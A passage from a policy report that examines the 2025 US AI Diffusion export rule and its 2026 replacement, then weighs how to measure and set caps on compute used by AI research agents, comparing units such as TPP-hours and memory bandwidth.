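A company's treatment under the rule depended on both where the chips were going and where the company or its ultimate parent was headquartered. A Chinese company could not get the treatment given to allies by buying through a subsidiary in France.

### The numerical limits

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. TPP is easy to calculate from a data sheet, but it does not show how busy a chip is. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The cap for each middle-group country was 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027, so

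790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the same figure of 50,000 chips per country. A government that promised to protect the chips could have its cap raised to up to double that, or roughly 100,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. For comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is about 35 times the basic cap.

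| Route | Whose chips counted together | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption | One buyer and its parent company | 26.9 million TPP per calendar year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | All licensed buyers in one middle-group country | 790 million TPP in total, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| National validated end user | One company in one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
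| Universal validated end user | One company and its parents and subsidiaries, worldwide | 25 percent of its computing outside the allied group and 7 percent in any one country there; for US companies, 50 percent outside the US | Depends on the company's size |

A validated end user was a data center company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved in advance. National status was open to companies from any country outside the restricted group, but each approval covered only one country. The compute limit for national status rose every quarter until it reached eight times its starting level. BIS chose the limits to keep each company about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. It planned to review the limits every year and set none beyond 2027.

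Universal status was only for companies based in the allied group. A single approval let them build data centers in many countries, subject to the percentages in the table. For example, an American cloud company with a million H100s had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one, so it needed at least four of those countries to use its full allowance. If the company doubled its fleet, it could double the number of chips it put in each country. The compute shares that AI Futures Project proposes for American developers would grow with the fleet in the same way.

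The "country cap" excluded chips owned by validated end users, so it did not limit the total number of chips in a country. BIS could approve several validated end users in the same country. By 2027, two national validated end users could have held 640,000 H100s between them while other buyers in the country shared 50,000.

Small orders did not count toward a country's cap either, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The rule treated buyers with the same ultimate parent as one, which would have stopped a company from splitting a large order among its subsidiaries. But it did not limit the number of unrelated buyers. Thirty companies in one country could each have bought 1,700 H100s a year, or 51,000 in total, slightly more than the country's cap for all three years. BIS would have known about these purchases, because exporters had to send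 it a certificate from the buyer within 30 days of shipment, but the exemption set no countrywide limit for it to enforce.

### Who would have counted the chips

For ordinary licences, exporters had to file a separate application for each capped country, add up the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips, and attach a purchase order. The Bureau of Industry and Security would total the TPP licensed for each country from 2025 onward, publish the running totals, and refuse further applications once a country reached its cap. Licences would generally expire after one year, making it harder for a company to reserve part of the cap without using it.

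The cap applied to the "cumulative installed base", so chips that broke, got lost or left the country would stop counting. If a country had received 45,000 licensed H100s and 2,000 of them failed, its buyers could order another 7,000. But the rule required regular reports of such losses only from validated end users. For everyone else, BIS would have known how many chips it had licensed but not necessarily how many were still running. The cap also excluded chips exported before 2025, so the total would not have matched a physical count in a country that already had many.

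Validated end users had to do much more. Twice a year they had to give BIS an inventory of their chips at each facility, including purchases, transfers and losses. They had to keep records for five years and let officials inspect these and the sites. An accredited outside assessor had to certify their security every year. National validated end users also had to list their customers and show how they could verify that their chips stayed in the approved country. One suggested method was to time signals between the chips and nearby secure servers, since a signal that returns quickly cannot have travelled far. A company that broke the rules could lose its status in one country or worldwide.

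The rule's text was detailed but contained contradictions. The introduction describes BIS adding up licensed chips "in a given calendar year", which could suggest that the cap resets each January, while the regulation uses a cumulative total from 2025. Validated end users' reports are due in January and July in one passage and in February and August in another. Read literally, part of the inventory requirement covers facilities in allied countries but not those in middle-group countries, where the tightest limits applied. BIS was still inviting comments and might have fixed these problems later, but a company facing penalties would need to know which version to follow.

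### The case for the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to keep the most advanced models, and the chips needed to train them, away from hostile governments and terrorists, who might use them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical and biological weapons. Earlier controls had focused on shipments to China and other countries of concern, but BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where the controls did not apply. A worldwide licence requirement would let the government see where large numbers of chips were going and who owned them.

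The rule was also meant to slow the spread of the largest clusters and most capable models, so that governments could learn what each generation of models could do, and developers could prepare safeguards, before the technology was widespread. Meanwhile, the rule did not restrict people in middle-group countries from using American models over the internet. The caps would also have encouraged data center companies to improve their security to qualify for validated status, which allowed them to buy many more chips.

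Later trade patterns suggest that the concern about third countries was justified. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies, which could not legally buy the best chips, could apparently rent time on them in data centers abroad.

### The objections

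Several prominent American AI and technology companies said the caps would hurt US business without solving the security problem, while other AI companies supported the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). Chipmakers stood to lose sales in any country that reached its cap. Nvidia and AMD announced major deals to supply Saudi Arabia hours after the rule's withdrawal, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*.

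Cloud companies would have had to plan their data centers around the percentage caps. They would also have had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips went to a new site and 60 days before moving chips between countries. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both would have needed approval. These requirements would have favored large companies that could spread the cost of compliance over many sites.

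The rule made access to computing depend on US approval for countries in the middle group, which included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also divided the European Union, with 10 member states in the allied group and 17 in the middle group. Poland therefore had a cap, unlike Germany, although both belong to the single market. A country could obtain a higher cap by giving security assurances. However, if either that country or the United States ended an agreement covering national validated end users, those companies could lose their status.

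A capped country might also have turned to Chinese suppliers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that when the Trump administration withdrew the rule, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US export controls. That warning might discourage some buyers without increasing their access to American chips.

The companies' claim that the caps missed the security problem is partly right. The rule restricted rented computing for training the most advanced models, but it expressly allowed validated end users to rent out chips for inference. A Chinese company could have rented chips this way even if the country caps had worked perfectly. The caps would still have limited how many chips unvalidated companies could accumulate in countries such as Malaysia, which was a large part of BIS's goal.

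### Withdrawal and replacement

The Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Companies would have had to start complying two days later. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. It planned to negotiate chip exports country by country instead of applying the same cap to all. Older controls stayed in force, including licence requirements for China and most of the Middle East.

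In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased one of those older controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse certain chip exports to China and Macau with case-by-case review. It also introduced a cap that limited total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to 50 percent of the number shipped for use in the United States. If a manufacturer shipped 200,000 chips of one model to American users, it could ship at most 100,000 to China and Macau.

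BIS did not formally repeal the Diffusion Rule until 19 November 2026, when a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" took effect. The repeal ended the country groups, the caps, the small-order exemption and the validated end users for data centers, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center that gives companies based in China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s). BIS reviews applications case by case, so it can approve access above that level.

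The threshold depends on who uses the computing, wherever the chips are. It covers access through intermediaries, and BIS adds up the computing at linked data centers. Chips already installed can also come under the rule if a data center starts serving a restricted customer, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must check who owns a data center's customers. If the data center refuses to provide this information, BIS will presume the supplier knows of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

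BIS also extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. About 40 other countries already had such requirements, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without a licence, but must report every month. A separate requirement covers the United Arab Emirates but exempts preapproved companies.

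It is too early to judge the new rule. Data centers that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing as a service, and it supported a bill to extend its authority. BIS now maintains that its 2023 controls already prohibited such services for Chinese companies.

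### What a research cap could borrow

The Diffusion Rule specified much that OpenAI left open in its 20 percent promise. It fixed the unit, the period and, for universal validated end users, the total from which to calculate the percentages. That total was the TPP of all advanced chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. A research cap could use similar wording to stop a developer from evading the cap by moving its agents to a subsidiary. But it would also have to count chips the developer rents, which the Diffusion Rule counted toward the cloud company's total.

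The caps would not have limited research agents. The American cloud company with a million H100s could have used all of them for AI research and still complied, as long as enough of them were in the right countries. A separate restriction on use barred validated end users from training the most advanced closed models, those requiring at least 10²⁶ operations, outside the allied group or for companies based outside it. The rule left inference unrestricted unless the United States imposed equivalent restrictions on computing at home. A domestic cap on research inference might therefore have allowed limits abroad, but no such cap existed.

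A research cap would also be harder to check than a limit on location. When a company exports a chip, there is a purchase order, a shipment and often a licence. A developer can switch the same chip from customers to research agents without moving any hardware, and the only record may be in its own logs. The 2026 rule comes closer to this problem because it requires data centers to find out who their customers are. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials may therefore have to determine what some chips are used for as well as who is using them.

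The Diffusion Rule provides almost no evidence about whether inspectors could verify a cap, because BIS never enforced it. As preparation for enforcement, *New BIS License Types C76* announced codes that exporters could use to record shipments to universal and national validated end users. But the rule was withdrawn before the first inventories were due in the summer of 2025, so officials could never compare them with the chips in the data centers. The stated reasons for the withdrawal were economic and diplomatic.

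## Which unit to count compute in

The Diffusion Rule counted chips by their rated arithmetic performance, which was enough to limit how much hardware a country could install. A research budget has to limit what the hardware does, and much of research agents' work is generating text. Two chips with the same rated performance can generate text at quite different speeds, so the choice of unit affects how much research a budget allows, even if the number in the law stays the same.

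### The candidate units

| Unit | What it measures | Who can check it | How a developer could look smaller without doing less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hour | Time a chip was available, or time it was working | Cloud providers, from bills; inspectors, from an inventory | Move agents to its fastest chips |
| H100-equivalent hour | Chip-hours weighted by rated operations per second | Anyone with the chip-hours and the data sheets | Use chips with modest arithmetic and fast memory |
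| TPP-hour | Chip-hours weighted by operations per second times bit length | Same as for H100-equivalents | Same as for H100-equivalents |
| FLOP performed | Arithmetic the chips carried out | Whoever can read counters on the chips | Calculate the figure from a formula that leaves out overhead |
| Tokens generated | Text the agents produced | The developer, from its own logs | Give agents a larger model that needs fewer tokens |
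| Energy | Electricity the chips and building drew | The utility, or an inspector with a meter | Buy chips that do more work per watt |
| Dollars | What the developer paid | Financial auditors | Sign cheaper long-term contracts |

Chip-hours, H100-equivalent hours and TPP-hours all multiply time by a rating fixed in advance. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls this a theoretical compute budget and contrasts it with an empirical one based on measurements from the hardware. A cloud company can calculate the theoretical budget from records it already keeps of which chips each customer had and for how long, and customers can hardly alter those records. Counting operations requires more access, since reading a chip's counters may require the manufacturer's software. A customer could also rewrite its programs to distort some measurements, though the programs would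 probably run more slowly.

The theoretical figure is an upper limit because it includes hours when the chips were idle. This makes it suitable for a cap, since a developer could not get around the cap by claiming that its agents' chips were not in use. But the bill is independent evidence only if someone else issues it, and a developer that owns its data centers keeps both the provider's and the customer's records.

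A token is a poor unit because the compute needed to generate one depends on the model. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter (a weight the model uses for that token). A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore does ten times as much arithmetic per token as one with 10 billion. A cap on tokens would encourage a developer to give its agents the largest model it had. It would also miss most of the agents' experiments, which use chips without generating text.

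Dollars are easy to audit but hard to convert into compute, as the estimate of 8 to 51 chips for OpenAI's median researcher showed. An outside meter can measure energy, though the reading depends on each chip's power draw and on cooling.

### Why inference strains units built for training

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the prompt, processing many tokens at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and for each new token the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, along with stored results from the text so far, called the KV cache. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, explains that arithmetic usually limits prefill while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, usually limits decode. If a chip can calculate and fetch at the same time, then

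time for a step ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak arithmetic) and (bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

A chip's balance point is its peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it balances at about 590 operations per byte. In Liu's main example, a large model answering 64 requests at once does about 11 operations per byte in decode, so the H100's arithmetic units would be idle most of the time.

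Serving many requests together helps, because the chip fetches the weights once for all of them. But each request has its own KV cache, which takes up memory and bandwidth and so limits how many requests a developer can serve together. Training has less of this problem because it processes large blocks of text at once, which is why peak arithmetic became the usual measure of a chip.

### The H20 against the H100

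Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States restricted exports of chips with high rated arithmetic. Liu lists it at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 4.0 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Two other papers, *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?* (2026) and *AReaL-Hex* (2025), give the same bandwidth and 148 trillion 16-bit operations, which is consistent, since the chip runs at half the speed on numbers twice as long. By either figure,

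H20: 296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368 TPP

H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The H20 therefore has 15 percent of the H100's TPP and 119 percent of its bandwidth. For a decode step that reads 50 gigabytes and does 11 operations per byte, the H100 needs 14.9 milliseconds to fetch the data and 0.3 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. The H20 needs 12.5 and 1.9 milliseconds, so it finishes first.

Suppose a budget allows 1,000 H100s to run research agents for a month, and the developer uses H20s instead. The table assumes each chip reaches the same fraction of its rating.

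| Unit of the budget | H20s allowed | Decode, compared with 1,000 H100s | Prefill, compared with 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 1,000 | 1.2 times | 0.15 times |
| TPP-hours or H100-equivalent hours | 6,686 | 8 times | The same |
| Hours weighted by bandwidth | 838 | The same | 0.13 times |

A budget in TPP-hours would let the developer generate eight times as much text by changing its hardware. A budget in tokens or FLOP performed would allow about the same amount of text on either fleet if both ran the same model, because the same text takes about the same number of operations on either chip. A budget in dollars would depend on prices. *AReaL-Hex* compares a mixed cluster of 56 H20s and H800s (another Nvidia chip made for China) with a cluster of 24 H800s, matched by cost, so a given sum can buy more than twice as many chip-hours in one fleet as in another.

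Measurements broadly support the bandwidth figures. Liu measured 81 percent of the H20's rated bandwidth on a working cluster, and *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports 86 to 90 percent on Nvidia's H200. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) claimed that one of Nvidia's three new chips for China was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at language model inference. They probably meant the H20, which has 19 percent more bandwidth than the H100.

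Real agents do both prefill and decode. If a job spent half its time on an H100 in prefill and half in decode, an H20 would run it at about 27 percent of the H100's speed. If the job were 90 percent decode, the figure would be about 70 percent. Both figures are higher than the 15 percent that TPP implies. A developer with both chips could do better than these averages by running prefill on the H100s and decode on the H20s, since systems that separate the two phases already exist.

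### Operations performed and utilisation

Chan and colleagues chose FLOP performed for their metric of how developers distribute compute. It seems the fairest unit because it counts work done instead of what the hardware could do, but it makes inference look tiny beside training. In Liu's decode example, an H20 running at 80 percent of its rated memory bandwidth uses 12 percent of its peak arithmetic. By the same calculation, an H100 would use about 1.5 percent, although its memory bandwidth would leave little room to go faster.

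In the earlier example, the invented developer's research agents used 7.2 million of its 72 million available chip-hours, or 10 percent. If training and experiments ran at half the chips' peak arithmetic and all inference was decode at 1.5 percent of peak, the agents would account for only about 0.5 percent of the FLOP. Some of their work would be prefill, which would raise the share, but a 10 percent cap measured in FLOP would probably still never restrain this developer. The ratio of internal to external inference, which Chan and colleagues recommend watching, depends much less on the unit because both quantities are inference.

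It is also unclear which operations to count. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire et al., 2026) profiled four models on an H100 with Nvidia's own tools. The chip multiplies matrices in blocks of 64 rows. In decode, each request fills one row, so one request fills a sixty-fourth of the block and eight requests fill an eighth. For batches of one to eight requests, the readings overstated useful arithmetic by 8 to 64 times. If a developer calculated its FLOP from tokens and parameters, and an inspector took the chip's readings at face value, the developer's figure would be far lower, though both figures would be defensible.

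The percentage that operators usually call utilisation is not enough to decide which unit to use. For the main matrix multiplications, Siavashi and colleagues measured 73 to 97 percent when the model read a new prompt (prefill) and 6.5 to 12.7 percent in decode. When most of the prompt was already cached, as in a long conversation, prefill could fall to about the level of decode. An agent that keeps returning to the same code may therefore spend little time on arithmetic even while reading.

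For these reasons, low utilisation is weak evidence that chips were idle. If a developer multiplied its agents' chip-hours by a utilisation reading, it could cut its declared research inference roughly tenfold while running just as many chips.

### Number precision

Models can work with numbers of 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers are faster to multiply and fetch. On the H100, TPP is almost the same at 16 and 8 bits because halving the length doubles the speed. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 15,824.

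Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit operations, or by 16-bit operations for chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic. An older chip that did 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and had no 8-bit mode would count as half an H100 under Epoch's definition but as a whole one in TPP.

The newest chips add 4-bit arithmetic, and manufacturers' headline figures for it often assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, which roughly doubles the rating. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips have a widely quoted 4-bit speed of 18,000 to 20,000 trillion operations per second, but about half that without sparsity. Even the lower figure is 4.5 to 5 times the H100's 8-bit speed, or 2.3 to 2.5 times the H100's TPP once speeds are multiplied by bit length. If a rule specified only "operations per second",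 one Blackwell chip could therefore count as anywhere from about two to ten H100s.

Developers can also do more within a budget by lowering precision. Moving agents from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic might halve the chip-hours they need when arithmetic is the limit, without changing the number of FLOP. If the law multiplied operations by their bit length, the declared figure would halve for the same output. The H100 and H200 cannot do 4-bit arithmetic, but they can store the KV cache in 4 bits, as *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* demonstrates. Compared with 16 bits, that cuts the cache data the chip reads by up to three quarters. The chip's ratings do not change, so the level of a cap has to allow for this kind of efficiency gain.

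### Fleets with several kinds of chip

Raw chip-hours are least useful when a developer owns chips of very different speeds. The fleet below is hypothetical. The TPU rating comes from Epoch AI, the AMD rating is based on the chip's approximate TPP, and the Trainium rating is assumed.

| Chip | Number | Rating in H100s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 40,000 | 1 | 40,000 |
| AMD MI325X | 10,000 | 1.3 | 13,000 |
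| Google TPUv7 | 20,000 | 2.3 | 46,000 |
| Amazon Trainium | 30,000 | 0.65 | 19,500 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 118,500 |

If research agents were capped at 20 percent of chip-hours, this developer could reserve all its TPUs for them, leave the slower chips to customers, and still comply. The agents would then have 39 percent of the developer's rated arithmetic.

Even the name of a chip may not be specific enough. Siavashi and colleagues used the NVL version of the H100, which performs about 16 percent fewer 16-bit operations per second than the standard SXM version but has about 16 percent more memory bandwidth. *AReaL-Hex* lists the H800 at 756 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, while *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?* lists it at 989 trillion and 3.35 terabytes per second, presumably because they describe different versions. An inventory should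 therefore record the exact model, and the law should specify which version of the H100 is the standard.

### The principles of Casper, Bailey and Schreier

Export rules rate hardware but do not tell a developer which activities to count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for that, written for laws that regulate a model once its development passes a threshold:

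1. Count everything the developer spends on a project, including failed attempts.
2. Leave out what other people spent to make free, open resources.
3. Exempt work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that auditors can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly.

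Counting all compute matters most for research, because most experiments lead nowhere and a budget that ignored discarded ones would miss a large part of what agents do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, had recommended leaving out discarded branches of a model's development. Casper and colleagues object that developers could use such exclusions to hide much of their work. Counting all compute also means including operations that the hardware carried out but the final model did not strictly need. For decode, this seems to favour counting the empty rows that Siavashi and colleagues found, which could make the declared total up to 64 times the useful arithmetic.

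Separate limits on cost and compute would help when a developer buys inference from another company. The developer may not know how many chips ran the model, but the invoice shows how much it spent. Without a spending limit, a developer could keep the compute used on its own chips under the cap by having its agents call a competitor's model.

The exemption for risk reduction would keep a cap from discouraging safety research. Casper and colleagues would require the developer to show that the exempt work does not also improve capabilities, but they acknowledge that the two kinds of work are hard to distinguish. AI Futures Project has proposed making companies publish their safety research, which is one response to that problem.

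The principles leave open how to treat research agents. They define development as curating data, training models, building the software around them and testing, and they exclude human labour and operations. When an agent writes training code that an engineer used to write, an accountant could count its inference as development or exclude it as a substitute for human labour. Casper and colleagues also leave it uncertain whether to include basic research that might benefit several later models. A budget for a whole laboratory covers a period instead of a project, so nobody has to divide an agent's time among models. It would still need an explicit rule that agents' inference counts.

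The principles also don't help with conversion. Casper and colleagues suggest that compute is unambiguous even when devices use different amounts of power for the same calculation. This is roughly true for training on similar chips but much less true for inference, as the H20 shows.

### A unit with two parts

One remedy is to rate each chip by both its arithmetic and its bandwidth, and count it at the higher of the two:

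weight = the larger of (TPP ÷ 15,832) and (memory bandwidth ÷ 3,350 gigabytes per second)

| Chip | Arithmetic, in H100s | Bandwidth, in H100s | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| AMD MI325X | About 1.3 | About 1.8 | About 1.8 |

An average of the two ratings would put the H20 at 0.67, and a developer could still gain by using it only for decode. Taking the higher rating removes that advantage because it assumes the developer gives each chip the work it does best. This overstates the compute of a company that uses H20s for prefill, but that company could move prefill to other chips.

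US law already combines the two measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 policy on exports to China covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A 25 percent US tariff on certain chips uses ranges for both, according to JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*. One pair of ranges captures the H200 but not the H100, which has the same TPP and less bandwidth. These rules show that officials can define and apply both ratings, although they classify individual chips, whereas a research budget would have to add up the weights over time.

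Under the export policy, an independent American laboratory also confirms the chips' specifications before each shipment, and can do so by testing a sample it chooses. The exporter must explain any change in the specifications since launch. A regulator could require the same tests before adding a chip to its conversion table.

Even two ratings do not predict speed exactly. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) ran a small model on an H100 and on the cheaper L40S, which has less than half the bandwidth. The H100 had better ratings, but the L40S matched or beat it on four of the model's five main types of layer, because the calculations were too small to use the H100 fully. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) found that the ranking of two other accelerators in decode changed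 as the text grew longer. Memory capacity also affects speed. Nvidia claims that the H200 is up to twice as fast as the H100 at inference, more than its bandwidth alone would suggest, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* notes that it also has 76 percent more memory, which helps with long texts.

These cases limit how precise a regulator can expect the unit to be, but they are not a reason to return to TPP. The L40S result came from a small model, and a developer running frontier models for thousands of agents has much more work to keep its chips busy. The errors in a two-part unit would probably be much smaller than the eightfold gap that the H20 creates in TPP-hours. A regulator could reduce these errors by running a few standard tasks on each chip, with both short and long texts, and raising the weight of any chip that performs much better than its ratings suggest.

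New chips and software would make the table outdated, so it would need regular revision. Casper and colleagues suggest updating accounting standards in general quarterly or half-yearly. Each new table should apply only from the start of the next reporting period. Otherwise a developer that ran no extra agents could exceed its cap because an official changed the H20's weight.

Developers should also declare raw chip-hours for each exact model of chip and leave the conversion to the regulator. The declarations would then match inventories and cloud bills, which list chips by model, and the regulator could recalculate totals for earlier periods whenever the conversion table changed.

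## Where to set a cap or reporting threshold

Even when a regulator can convert every chip to a common unit, lawmakers still have to decide how much research compute is too much. A limit of 5 percent can be strict or lax, depending on what total it is a percentage of, the period it covers and whether it changes as the industry grows. Its effect also depends on how much research progress changes with compute, which nobody has measured well.

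### Whom each kind of cap favours

A cap can be a share of a developer's fleet or a fixed amount of compute. The table shows how many H100-equivalents each of three hypothetical developers could use for research under three possible rules.

| Rule | Large developer (1,000,000) | Middle-sized developer (100,000) | New developer (5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of the fleet | 50,000 | 5,000 | 250 |
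| 5,000 for every developer | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 percent or 2,000, whichever is more | 50,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |

A cap set as a share of each developer's compute preserves the lead of the largest developer, which keeps 200 times as much research compute as the newcomer. It also favours companies with many customers, because they can earn money from the other 95 percent of their compute. A start-up that has no product yet uses nearly all its chips for research, so a 5 percent cap might put it out of business.

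A fixed amount favours small developers. The newcomer in the table could carry on as before, while the large developer would have to cut its research to half a percent of its fleet. The third rule exempts small laboratories without giving the large ones equal treatment.

Developers would try to enlarge their allowance under either kind of cap. A 5 percent share would reward expansion, because a company gains one research chip for every 20 it buys. If the cap were a fixed amount, a company could gain a second allowance by splitting in two, so the law would have to count affiliated companies together, as the Diffusion Rule did.

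A cap on a whole country leaves its government to divide the allowance among companies. Dividing it by past use would protect established companies, dividing it equally would help small ones, and auctioning it would help the richest. In an agreement between countries, allowing each the same amount of compute would favour the country with less, while allowing each the same percentage of its own compute would favour the country with more.

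The period over which use is averaged also matters. If the middle-sized developer had to keep its research agents below 10 percent of its chip-hours on average over a month, it could run them on all 100,000 chips for three days and then stop. With a yearly average, it could do so for 36 days. A limit on peak use would prevent such bursts, but it would be hardest on small developers, which may need most of their chips for a single experiment. Large developers can run many experiments side by side and keep the total steady. A monthly average limit combined with a peak limit two or three times as high would leave some room for bursts without letting the developer use all its chips for research agents at once.

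A reporting threshold should be low enough that a developer reports to the regulator before reaching the cap. The right level depends on how fast research inference grows between reports. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That is tenfold a quarter, or about 2.2-fold a month. If this growth continued, a 10 percent cap would need a threshold of 1 percent with quarterly reports, or about 4.6 percent with monthly ones. The share cannot keep growing this fast, since it cannot exceed 100 percent, but while it does, a threshold just below the cap would give no warning.

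### How much a cut slows research

Economists often describe the response of research to compute with a power law:

pace of progress ∝ (research compute)^ε

Research compute here includes training, experiments and agents. The exponent ε is an elasticity, meaning that a 1 percent rise in research compute raises the pace by about ε percent. If a developer cuts research from 50 percent of its fleet to 5 percent, the pace falls to

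(5 ÷ 50)^ε = 0.1^ε

of what it was. With ε = 1/2, that is 32 percent. With ε = 0.3 the developer would keep half its pace, and with ε = 1 only a tenth.

No one has measured ε directly, but spending gives a rough indication. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company gets as much research as it can for its money, the elasticity of research effort to each input equals that input's share of spending. Otherwise the company could do more research by moving money between inputs. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up nearly all the rest, ε would be about two thirds, provided that doubling research effort doubled the pace. It would be lower if some of the extra effort duplicated other work. A value of one half is therefore plausible, but the argument holds only for small changes, not for a tenfold cut.

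For a large cut, what matters is whether researchers can make up for missing compute. The opposite answers in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* come from comparing how much compute laboratories bought per employee with the price of compute relative to wages. The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, is 2.58. The second is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. To see the difference, suppose compute and staff each account for half of research spending and the developer cuts its compute by 90 percent without hiring anyone. Research effort would fall to

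- 46 percent of its old level if σ = 2.58;
- 32 percent if σ = 1, which is the same as ε = 1/2;
- 10 percent if σ = 0.

The data cannot show which is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies, all from before AI agents did much research. The calculation also assumes that research compute always equalled a third of training compute, but Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. A wrong ratio would not affect the second estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant, but the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over the years.

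The second estimate assumes that discoveries depend on how many experiments a developer can run at nearly the size of its largest models. If a cap shrank the training runs along with the experiments, each experiment would need less compute, so the cap would slow discoveries less than the 10 percent figure implies, though the developer would still be building smaller models.

Researchers are similarly divided. Those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected the time needed for experiments to hold back progress even if AI supplied unlimited cognitive labour. But they thought AI could get much more out of limited compute by designing better experiments, running them at smaller scale and catching subtle bugs. They guessed, with great uncertainty, that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster overall. In an older survey by CSET, a technology policy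 centre at Georgetown University, more AI researchers named talent than compute as the main limit on their choice of projects. Most respondents were not running experiments at the scale of today's frontier companies, so the survey is weak evidence about ε at those companies.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence on substitution between labour and compute inconclusive and suggest how companies could improve it. The best but most expensive method would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff time and experimental compute. A company could save money by varying AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A government planning to set a cap could ask for the survey immediately and pay for a few of the experiments.

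Even the rough method fails for a cap on agents' inference alone, because no laboratory publishes what share of its research spending goes to agents. Cutting agents' compute by a tenth would reduce research effort by about half a percent if that share were 5 percent, and by 4 percent if it were 40 percent. A cap on agents would therefore have more effect as companies relied on them more.

### How growth erodes a cap

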